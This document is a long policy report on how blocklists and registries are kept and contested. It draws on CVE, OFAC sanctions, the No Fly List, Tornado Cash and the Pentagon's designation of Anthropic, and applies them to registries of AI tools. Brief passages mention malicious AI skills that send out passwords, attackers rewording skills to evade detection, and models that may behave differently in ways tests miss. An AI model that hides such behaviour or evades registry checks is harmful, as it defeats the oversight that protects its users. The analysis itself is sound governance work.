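The US government has also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that would use AI to help coordinate work on vulnerabilities. Experts regard the government's promises as overblown but think the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). If VulnCheck's 1.4% exploitation rate holds, attackers will exploit only about 1,400 of the first 100,000 flaws of 2026, so good advice on priorities would save a lot of work. But a clearinghouse would do little about fabricated reports unless it tested reports before passing them on.

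Software projects can also become CNAs and issue entries for their own products. Participants in the SQLite forum recommended this to Hipp, who looked at the procedure and replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process". Becoming a CNA would give SQLite the first decision on reports about its own code, but a project that issues its own entries may be tempted to leave some out.

Simple checks before publication look like the easiest improvement. A program that only tested whether an advisory's functions and line numbers existed would have caught three of the six SQLite entries that JFrog examined in detail. Running the demonstrations would have cast doubt on all six. These checks are much harder for software whose source code is secret, and a careful forger could name real functions. Some genuine flaws appear only under special conditions, so a failed demonstration should lead a CNA to contact the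 maker and the reporter rather than reject the report outright.

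## How those who are listed can contest it

SQLite's author could refute the false CVE entries because he had read the advisories and knew his own code. A person on a sanctions list may lose a bank account or a business, and often can't see the evidence behind the entry. The longest legal record of challenges to a listing therefore comes from sanctions lists and, in the United States, from the No Fly List.

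### How the US Treasury's list works

OFAC does not warn people before it adds them to the SDN list, because they could then move their money out of reach. It needs only reason to believe that someone meets the criteria in a sanctions order, and it may rely on classified evidence. A listed person still owns the frozen property but cannot spend it, sell it or give it away without a licence.

The freeze also covers any unlisted company in which blocked persons together own at least half, and this 50% rule applies at each link in a chain of ownership. If a blocked person owns half of company A, which owns half of B, which owns half of C, the rule blocks all three, although the person's economic share of C is only 12.5%. C has no entry to contest, so it usually has to change its owners or wait for OFAC to delist the blocked person.

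Listed persons can petition OFAC for removal on either of two grounds, according to OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide*. The first is that the entry never had a sufficient basis, for instance because OFAC mistook one person for another. A petition on this ground requires evidence that existed before the listing. The second is that circumstances have changed, for instance because the person has resigned from the relevant post.

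OFAC moved delisting petitions from email to an online portal on 29 June 2026 (Curtis, *OFAC Launches Reconsideration Portal and Publishes New Guidance to Streamline Delisting Petitions*, 2026). Petitioners can also use the portal to request a list of the unclassified sources that support the entry, which OFAC calls a "courtesy document". If OFAC denies a petition, the petitioner may apply again, but OFAC can refer to its earlier decision unless the new petition includes new arguments or evidence.

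The office that made the entry also decides the petition and has no fixed deadline for doing so. A petitioner can sue, but American courts usually defer to OFAC on national security, and judges may read classified evidence that the petitioner never sees.

### What a fair procedure needs

A fair procedure gives the listed party notice of the entry, the reasons for it and a chance to answer them. A reviewer independent of the maintainer then considers the case and can order a remedy, such as removing the entry.

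American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and how much further safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. The test can allow the government to act first and hear the person afterwards. The later hearing must then be a real one, because it is the first time anyone tests the evidence against the person's own account.

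### The Kadi judgments

A UN Security Council committee listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi in October 2001 as a suspected supporter of Osama bin Laden, and the European Union froze his funds. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze. The Court accepted that the EU could freeze funds without warning, but the EU had never told Kadi the reasons or given him a chance to answer. The Court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure.

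The European Commission sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons, considered his comments and relisted him that November. Formally, he now had notice, reasons and a chance to answer. In July 2013 the Court ruled for him again. According to the journal abstract *Commission v. Kadi*, most of the reasons were specific enough for him to answer, but when he denied them, the authorities produced no supporting evidence. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that the Commission had no evidence to produce because it held only the UN's summary. It had copied another maintainer's entry without being able to check it, much as databases copied the SQLite entries.

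Under the 2013 judgment, authorities may have good grounds for withholding evidence from a listed person, but judges will disregard any reason for the listing that the material before them does not support. One well-supported reason can be enough to keep the person on the list.

The UN had already lifted its own measures against Kadi in 2012, according to FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013), so his win in the second judgment probably mattered more to other listed people than to him.

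### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, after criticism that people on its Al-Qaida list could not get an independent review. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner and sends a recommendation to the committee that keeps the list. Since 2011 a recommendation to delist takes effect after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep the entry or a member refers the case to the Security Council. As of 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the United Nations.

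The United Nations' *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) records that by March 2025 the committee had decided 105 petitions through the full process and granted 72 of them, or 69%. This is not an error rate for the whole list, because people with strong cases are more likely to petition, and the Ombudsperson asks whether an entry is justified now, not whether it was justified at the start.

The five most recent decisions each took between twelve and a half and fourteen months. In June 2024, the Security Council gave petitioners the right to a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's full report instead of a summary. The United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) describes the redacted copy as "a nearly complete overview". Petitioners receive it only after the decision, so it is most useful for a second petition.

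The office is fragile. Its head works on a consultant's contract that depends on budget approval. In 2025 a lack of travel money delayed an interview, and the committee had to extend the case by two months. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, told the committee that his contract and the office's structure did not fully guarantee its independence, but that nobody had ever tried to influence his recommendations (United Nations' *Ombudsperson remarks* (2023)). In March 2025 he gave notice of his resignation, effective 1 October. His office covered only the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State, so people on other UN lists had weaker protection.

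### The No Fly List

The US No Fly List is even harder to contest than a sanctions list, because the government does not publish the names. In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen US citizens and permanent residents sued after airlines refused to let them board. They had applied to the government's redress programme, but officials neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled the procedure unconstitutional, because people cannot correct an error if they don't know what the government believes about them. The government later told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

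Under a revised procedure from 2015, US citizens and permanent residents who are refused boarding can learn whether they are on the No Fly List and, where security allows, get an unclassified summary of the reasons. In 2019, an appeals court upheld this procedure for the remaining plaintiffs, even though the procedure offered no live hearing and let the government withhold evidence.

In *Ibrahim v. DHS*, secrecy about the reason for a listing hid a clerical error for years. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form told him to tick the lists she should *not* be on, but he did the opposite and so put her on the No Fly List. When she tried to board a flight in San Francisco in January 2005, police handcuffed and detained her. The government fought her case for years, partly by claiming state secrets, and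 the agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. In January 2014 a judge ordered the government to remove the effects of the error from its records. Showing a one-line statement of the reason to anyone who knew the file would probably have exposed the mistake in 2005.

Removal from a list may not be a sufficient remedy. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could not end a lawsuit just by taking the plaintiff off the No Fly List, because it had not ruled out putting him back for the same conduct.

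The table applies the five elements to these procedures.

| Procedure | Notice | Reasons | Chance to answer | Independent reviewer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC petition | After listing | Partial | In writing | Only in court | Removal |
| EU listing since 2013 | After listing | Yes, with evidence if challenged | In writing | Court | Annulment |
| UN Ombudsperson | After listing | Summary first, redacted report after the decision | In writing and by interview | Ombudsperson, but no court | Removal |
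| No Fly List before 2014 | None | None | Without knowing the allegations | Only in court | Removal, often unconfirmed |
| No Fly List since 2015 | On request, for US citizens and residents | Unclassified summary where possible | In writing | Only in court | Removal, with confirmation |

### People who only share a name

A list can harm people who aren't on it. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a dealer in California. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, a large American credit agency, which reported that his name matched one on OFAC's list. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, without using birth dates or other details to rule people out.

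Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had the same kind of alert. A jury awarded them about $7,300 each, or more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to third parties could claim damages for the inaccurate alerts. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because nobody else had seen their alerts.

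This leaves most of the people with a wrong match unable to sue until it has harmed them. A developer whose harmless tool has a false warning in a registry would also be unable to sue if no gateway had read the warning yet. Petitioning the maintainer would have done little for the people who were wrongly matched, since OFAC's entry was correct and the error lay in the matching, so complaints about a match have to go to whoever made it.

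### Why firms refuse more than the list requires

Over-compliance means refusing business that the law allows, out of fear of breaking it. Troutman (2026) observes that when OFAC lists someone, banks end relationships and business partners withdraw, often long after the conduct that led to the listing has stopped. Incentives are the main cause. OFAC can penalise a firm for dealing with a blocked person even if the firm did not know the person was blocked, and in 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A firm that turns away an innocent customer usually loses only the profit.

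Say a bank earns $200 a year from a customer and fears a penalty of $377,700. By the formula used earlier for unlisted tools, it should refuse the customer if the chance of a violation is above 200/377,900, or about one in 1,900. If it also had to pay the $5,000 that a wrongly refused customer loses, the threshold would be about one in 74. The bank therefore turns away a group of 500 customers in which only one is a real risk and the other 499 are innocent. Actual penalties are usually far below the maximum, which would make the bank less cautious, but it would still ignore what wrongly refused customers lose.

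Unclear rules make this worse. Until recently a company could treat the 50% rule as a clear line, because control by a blocked person did not count without ownership. In March 2026 OFAC published guidance on "sham transactions", which lists warning signs such as transfers to relatives and unnecessarily complex structures. Davis Polk's *OFAC guidance sham transactions erodes Fifty Percent Rule ownership* argues that firms can no longer rely on the 50% line where such signs exist, and that OFAC gives no examples of how to clear a suspicion. It adds that OFAC had already penalized or settled with firms that followed legal advice based on OFAC's public guidance. A cautious bank will probably refuse some companies with a blocked minority shareholder, and those companies cannot petition for removal because they are not on the list.

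AI registries give a company's security team the same incentive. Damages like those in the TransUnion case create the opposite incentive. A maintainer could also promise not to penalise companies that follow the list exactly, or require them to report how many harmless requests they refuse.

### Tornado Cash

The Tornado Cash case tested whether a sanctions list can include software that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a "mixer" on the Ethereum blockchain. Users deposit cryptocurrency in a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. To withdraw, they prove cryptographically that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. The pool runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that carry out a transaction whenever someone sends the right request. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to change the main contracts.

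OFAC listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. The Treasury said Tornado Cash had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. But the $7 billion was close to the total that had passed through it, including lawful transactions. The listing also covered associated wallet addresses and the project's website, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024).

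Within days, companies went further than the sanctions required. GitHub took down the source code and suspended developers' accounts. Someone then sent small sums from Tornado Cash to the public wallets of celebrities, who could not refuse them, and some cryptocurrency services automatically blocked wallets that had received such payments. In September OFAC explained that Americans could lawfully view, discuss and publish the code, and that enforcement in cases of unsolicited payments would not be a priority. GitHub restored the code soon afterwards.

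No owner could petition on behalf of the smart contracts, so six users sued. One had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine anonymously. The six lost in a federal district court in Texas in 2023 but won on appeal on 26 November 2024. The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. The lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines, which also carry out transactions by themselves, but the appeals court answered that a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

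The Treasury did not appeal. On 21 March 2025 it took Tornado Cash off the list, citing "novel legal and policy issues" and its own discretion rather than any mistake. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the district court argued that the case was now moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The court disagreed, and on 28 April it declared the listing unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it. The ruling mattered to the users because the Treasury had never promised not to list the software again.

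The victory did not protect the software's developers from criminal liability. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

The appeals ruling may also be narrow. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many decentralised projects keep some control over their services, and the court's reasoning does not seem to cover them. Most AI tools are in the same position, since somebody runs the server or can change the code. A model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded is a closer parallel, because its developer can no longer stop them using it. But the ruling depended on the wording of one statute, which Congress could change, and a government could list the developer instead.

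### Who may appeal when a registry lists an AI tool

A registry entry for an AI tool affects at least three parties. Suppose a maintainer lists a scheduling agent because it sends patients' details to a server the maintainer doesn't recognize. The developer knows what the server is for and can contest the facts. The hospital using the agent may accept the facts but need two weeks to replace it. The third party is a patient who cannot book an appointment and has probably never heard of the registry.

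The developer should therefore get notice, the reasons and a full appeal. The hospital also needs notice, and a way to ask for more time or an exception for its own use. The patient needs an answer from the hospital, which should be able to identify the entry that caused the refusal and correct a wrong match. OFAC similarly handles petitions against an entry separately from requests to release property "blocked in error".

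Deployers should also be able to appeal against the entry itself when the developer cannot or will not. An open-source tool may have an anonymous author, or one who gave up on it years ago, while hundreds of companies still depend on it. Tornado Cash users had to go to court to establish that they had an interest in contesting the listing of a tool they used. The maintainer could combine identical appeals into one case.

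Current AI registries have none of this. A publisher can at best open a GitHub issue, and the registry has no deadline for replying.

### How much a maintainer can explain

Explaining why a skill was blocked can help an attacker as well as an honest developer. If the maintainer says the skill's instructions contained a certain phrase, an attacker can rewrite the phrase and try again. If the maintainer instead says that version 2.3 sent passwords to a named address on 4 May, an attacker learns little, because they already know what their skill does. But an honest developer can check the claim and may find that an intruder altered the release.

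A maintainer can therefore usually publish what a tool did, which version did it and which rule it broke, while withholding how the maintainer detected the behaviour and who reported it. An independent reviewer should see the withheld information. The Ombudsperson works this way and has 22 standing arrangements for access to governments' classified information. The Ombudsperson has also warned that governments may share less if they expect publication, and the same may be true of a company that reports an attack on its own systems.

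The maintainer's choice is harder where the detection method is the only evidence, because a full explanation could help attackers as well as the developer contesting the entry. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 entries are wrong, and each wrong entry costs a developer $100,000. If full explanations let 25 more developers correct their entries, they would save $2.5 million. If each attack that succeeds because of the disclosures costs $500,000, five would cancel that saving. The maintainer could reduce the risk by giving the full explanation only to the reviewer at first, then publishing it once it can detect the attack another way.

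Removals need explanations as well. In Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Sanctions Delistings Increasingly Lacking Transparency, Former Official Says* (2025), former official Gudzowska worries that OFAC no longer defends its listings as it used to, and that this will encourage anyone with enough money to hire lawyers and lobbyists. When a tool is removed from a blocklist, a company that sees the change needs to know whether the entry was wrong, the developer fixed the problem or the maintainer changed its policy. The removal is evidence about the tool's safety only in the first two cases.

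### Acting first and reviewing quickly

The argument for acting without a hearing is as strong for malicious tools as for frozen money, because a warning gives a thief time to act. A long procedure also lets dishonest publishers exhaust a small maintainer, particularly now that they can use AI to write hundreds of plausible appeals. OFAC requires new evidence in a second petition, which is a sensible defence against this.

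The argument for review is that a maintainer hears only one side before it acts, so it will make mistakes that only the listed party can point out. The maintainer also has little reason to look for these mistakes. Ibrahim's case took nine years, although the mistake was wrongly ticked boxes on a form.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. For example, a maintainer might make 1,000 emergency blocks, 50 of them wrong. Each day, a harmful tool left available costs its victims $10,000, and a wrong block costs a developer the same amount. If the maintainer holds a three-day hearing before each block, the 950 harmful tools do $28.5 million of damage during the hearings. If it blocks first and takes 14 months to correct its mistakes, which is how long the Ombudsperson's slower cases take, the 50 developers lose about $213 million. If it blocks first and reviews each block within three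 days, they lose $1.5 million.

The figures are invented, and a developer would probably go out of business well before 14 months. But three days is realistic only if the maintainer has reviewers on standby, and the small volunteer group behind the MCP Registry does not. A maintainer in that position should probably limit emergency blocks to the number it can review in time, and attach a warning to everything else.

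## Capture of the body that keeps the list

Quick reviews help only if the reviewers are trying to get the right answer. A maintainer can follow a good procedure and still be subject to what economists and political scientists call capture, where it decides cases in favour of a company, an industry or a government at the expense of the people who rely on the list.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit, for instance by keeping competitors out. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where many farmers owned trucks, and lower where trucks competed more directly with the railways.

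Stigler explained capture by arguing that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a listing rule that shuts out rivals is worth $10 million to one company and costs 100,000 users $200 each, or $20 million in total. The company will spend $1 million on lawyers and lobbyists to keep the rule, but hardly any user will spend a day fighting over $200.

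On this account, almost any rule that benefits an industry looks suspicious. But Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), expect anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest requires, show that decisions have repeatedly moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. They had industries in mind, but the same test works for a funder or a government. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm, so a weakly captured registry is worth repairing.

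Honest error isn't capture under the stricter test, because nobody intended it. MITRE's publication of the fake SQLite entries was a bad mistake, but nothing suggests that MITRE wanted to favour anyone. Relying on industry expertise isn't capture either, since a software maker usually knows its own code best. Lawful political direction also falls outside the test. When the US government suspended its export rule during trade talks with China, exporters could fairly complain about the uncertainty, but the government had the authority to bargain with the rule. The case is different if officials use a list for a purpose that its governing law does not allow.

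The stricter test is hard to meet because companies rarely write down an intention to corrupt a list. It seems the right standard for accusing a maintainer, but Stigler's reasoning about incentives is more useful for designing a registry, because a designer can remove a temptation without proving that anyone has given in to it.

### Companies that list their own flaws

A software maker that becomes a CNA decides first whether a reported flaw in its own product receives a CVE entry. CISA described this conflict of interest in a September 2025 planning document, covered by The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*. Disclosing flaws helps a company's customers, but the company may prefer to disclose as few as possible to protect its sales and reputation.

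Some projects sought the role for a much better reason, which was to guard against bad CVE entries for their own software. In 2023 somebody obtained a CVE entry for an old bug in curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. The bug affected how long curl waits before retrying, and the NVD at first scored it 9.8 out of 10. The curl project became a CNA in January 2024, and the Linux kernel followed in February. In Hipp's forum thread about the fake SQLite entries, one participant cites MITRE's lack of validation and a flood of AI-written reports as a major reason such projects became CNAs, and another describes the role as "we police our own CVEs".

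The kernel developers have not used the role to hide flaws. They think almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so they give a number to nearly every fix that could affect security. This produces thousands of entries a year, which many users complain is too many. But a company that sells security products may lose customers over a long list of flaws, whereas a volunteer project loses little.

An audit could show whether a CNA errs more often by refusing real flaws or by listing false ones. Suppose a company receives 400 reports about its own products, lists 240 and refuses 160. Outside reviewers check 50 of the refusals at random and find that 15 concerned real flaws, which suggests about 48 among all 160. They also check 50 of the listings at random and find one that should not have been listed, which suggests about five among the 240. Honest mistakes would probably be more evenly balanced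 than 48 to five. The imbalance would be good evidence that the company's decisions had shifted away from the public interest, but not that the company intended this, because it might apply the same strict definition of a flaw to everyone. A sharp rise in refusals before each product launch would be stronger evidence of intent.

Taking the role away from software makers would be a drastic remedy. CVE board members told The Record that the authoritative sources on each flaw voluntarily contribute about 90% of the material in the database. A central staff would have to take over most of that work and would know the code less well.

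### The government that pays for CVE

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that MITRE's government contract to run the programme would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that if the contract lapsed, the website would stay up but MITRE would add no new entries. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment.

Members of the board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation on 16 April. They said in a press release that some of them had long worried about the "sustainability and neutrality" of a global resource depending on a single government sponsor. CISA responded that September by asserting that it should lead the programme. Nick Andersen, one of its senior officials, argued that private organisations would put shareholders ahead of national security and warned of "industry capture".

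Each side had a valid concern about the other. A foundation that lived on software makers' donations would depend on the companies whose flaws it lists, and a programme funded by a single government body can lose its budget for reasons unrelated to security. In public, the Foundation said the two organisations had compatible goals and proposed a non-profit charity as the right form for the programme.

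In private, several board members disputed CISA's claim to leadership, pointing out that the US government is one of about 470 contributors. According to The Record, US taxpayers had paid for about 2,264 of the nearly 23,500 entries from the previous six months, or 9.6%, most of them through MITRE. This is a fair argument about who does the work, but it is weak evidence of who has control, because if MITRE had stopped on 16 April, the database would have taken no new entries from any contributor.

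CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the programme, which used to compete for leftover money, now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. The board learned in January 2026 that funding would not lapse in March. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the Foundation, called the change huge, and the Foundation is reconsidering its plans.

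The board has not seen the contract. One member asked for it at several meetings, but MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request has gone unanswered. The board's 24 members mostly advise, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

None of this amounts to capture under the stricter test. The near-lapse showed that the programme depended on its funder, but there is no sign that the funder used that dependence to add or suppress an entry. The contract's secrecy makes the test hard to apply, however. If the contract let CISA delay entries for flaws that American intelligence agencies were using, for example, outsiders could not find out by requesting a copy. There is no evidence of such a clause, and publishing the contract would be the simplest way to check.

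### Directories whose owners compete in them

A company that runs a directory of AI tools may also sell tools that compete with those it lists. Anthropic, for instance, publishes its own plugins, and its directory terms let it remove other people's software for any reason. If it removed a rival's plugin to help its own, the removal would look the same as one made for security reasons.

Web search offers a documented precedent. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results while demoting rivals. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. The Commission did not have to prove intent under EU competition law, so it could win a case that might have failed Carpenter and Moss's test.

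An operator can favour itself without obvious dishonesty. Suppose refusing a harmless tool costs the operator $50,000 in lost commissions and accepting a harmful one costs it $1 million. By the formula used earlier for unlisted tools, it should refuse a tool if the chance of harm is above 50,000/1,050,000, or about 4.8%. If the tool competes with the operator's own product, refusing a harmless version also brings in $45,000 of extra sales, so the net loss falls to $5,000 and the threshold to about 0.5%. The operator would accept a non-competing calendar tool with a 2% chance of being harmful but refuse a rival's tool with the same risk, and it could sincerely give security as the reason.

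### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can list an AI supplier by name. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

The dispute began with a contract that let the military use Anthropic's Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a risk, or perhaps invoke a law to compel it to supply the models.

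Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Department's formal decision on 3 March was narrower and covered only its own systems and contracts. The Department also told its staff to remove Anthropic's products from the lists and marketplaces it uses to buy technology.

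The Department argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly defends the Department by arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

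Anthropic held that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It presented evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. It repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

The Department had relied on two laws, which sent the case to two courts. They reached opposite results.

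| Question | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk? | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a system so as to deny its function |
| Did the Department punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could it act first and hear Anthropic later? | No, it had shown no urgency | Yes, because it needed to move quickly |
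| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found the Department's conduct inconsistent with its stated fear of sabotage. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Anthropic about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

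The appeals court's majority held that motive did not matter under the second law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic may have noble intentions. But Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Department cannot use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk designation. CCIA, a trade body that supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves technology companies uncertain about working with the military.

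Both rulings remain in effect, so one designation is void and the other stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

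Whether this was capture depends on which court is right. Lin found that officials used a power meant for saboteurs to punish criticism, which would meet the stricter test for capture, with the government rather than the industry as the captor. The majority found that the Department excluded a supplier because it could not rely on the product, which would be lawful political direction.

The courts did not disagree about the Department's right to buy from someone else, which Lin expressly accepted. Declining to buy affects only the buyer's own systems, but a designation can also bind other companies. Under Hegseth's first announcement, a firm that sold tyres to the army could not have used Claude for its payroll. A government that only wants a more accommodating supplier does not need to restrict other companies, so it is reasonable to consider a designation's reach when judging motive.

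### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The report recommends barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Unlike the Anthropic designation, the ban is only a proposal.

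The chairs mainly argue that Chinese models get harder to remove with time. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Taxpayers later had to help pay to remove it. The report also finds that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

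Some evidence in the report weakens the case for a complete ban. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees conceded that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months, which is inconvenient but much quicker than removing equipment from a telephone network.

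The proposal also serves an industrial aim. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a separate bill that would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. American developers would gain from a ban whether or not the banned models were dangerous. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry politically driven and predict higher costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is Chinese state media with its own interest in the matter, but the prediction of higher costs is plausible.

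One way to separate the two aims is to ask whether the rule would apply to an American model with the same defect. If a Chinese and an American model both write insecure code in 3% of tests, a list based on that defect would bar both, while a list based on origin would bar only the Chinese one. Supporters of a ban can answer that origin matters in itself, because China's government could order a developer to plant something in the next release that no test would find. That is a serious argument for restricting Chinese models in weapons or power grids, but a much weaker one for restricting a contractor that uses a fixed, downloaded version to summarise public documents.

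Elected politicians may openly pursue security and industrial policy together, so the report is not evidence of capture. The danger of capture would come later, if an agency kept the list and could justify any entry by whichever aim was convenient. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the agency to give a security reason for each entry.

### What each safeguard blocks

Having separate bodies handle listings and appeals works best as protection against makers that judge their own products. A company has less to gain from refusing a genuine report if an outsider can overrule it. The CVE programme separates the two jobs poorly for MITRE's own entries. As a participant in Hipp's thread points out, MITRE administers the programme, supervises most other CNAs and issues entries itself, so a complaint about one of its entries may end up with MITRE. Separation offers little protection against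 the influence of a funder that pays both bodies.

Mixed funding addresses that problem. The US government awarded about $40 million for the CVE contract in the year before the crisis, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Split evenly among 470 contributors, that would be about $85,000 each, which Microsoft could easily pay but most volunteer projects could not. If ten large software makers paid $4 million each, the programme could survive the loss of any one of them, but all ten would prefer fewer entries about their own products. The money should therefore come from different kinds of payer, such as several governments, software makers, and the banks and hospitals that use the list. Even that would not stop a software maker from refusing reports in its role as a CNA, or a company from favouring its own tools in a directory it funds.

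Published reasons make it harder to use security as a pretext, as long as someone can check them against the facts. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the Department's 3 March determination until 19 March, after it had sued. Once the reasons were on record, Lin could compare the four-page memorandum behind them with the officials' emails. But the appeals court upheld the exclusion because the legal definition was broad enough to cover the reasons given, so a captured maintainer with vague criteria can win even when it publishes its real reasons.

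A public change log can expose an operator that treats rivals differently. If rivals' tools waited 30 days for approval and others waited six, the operator should explain the difference, though the rivals' tools may have been more complicated to review. An ordinary log contains only changes to the list, so it would miss the most common abuse by a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which is to refuse a report and leave no entry. The maintainer should log refusals too, and withhold technical details until users have had time to protect themselves.

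Fixed terms protect the people who decide what to list. A director with a six-year term, whom the funder can dismiss only for misconduct, can list a powerful company's product without fearing dismissal. An organisation on an 11-month contract has to think about renewal almost immediately. Fixed terms protect less well against industry influence, because a director may hope to work for one of the listed companies afterwards. A two-year ban on such jobs would help, but it might put off the experts a registry needs. A fixed term does not help in a company's own directory, where the person in charge is an employee with a duty to the company.

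The freedom to copy the list and leave is the main protection against a funder or operator that abuses its position. This freedom depends on an open licence, complete downloads and a numbering system that others can continue. During the CVE crisis, the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of numbers in case the system faltered, and The Stack reported that Luxembourg's computer incident centre had launched a decentralised scheme. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, proposes a database that partner countries would mirror, so that it would stay available if one host failed.

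Copying a list, however, does not fix its omissions, such as flaws that makers never listed. Users also cannot leave a list that the law makes binding. Website owners who dislike a private list of agents can load another, but a defence contractor that thinks the Pentagon is wrong about Anthropic still has to keep Claude out of the Department's systems.

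## One shared list or several

A maintainer's mistakes, honest or not, do more damage when everyone uses the same list. There are three basic arrangements:

- One central list, which every company enforces, as American banks do with the SDN list.
- A central list with local lists built on it. Each company or marketplace starts from the same entries and then adds or removes some, as the MCP Registry's subregistries do.
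- Rival lists, whose maintainers work separately. Each user picks one or more of them, as email operators do with blocklists.

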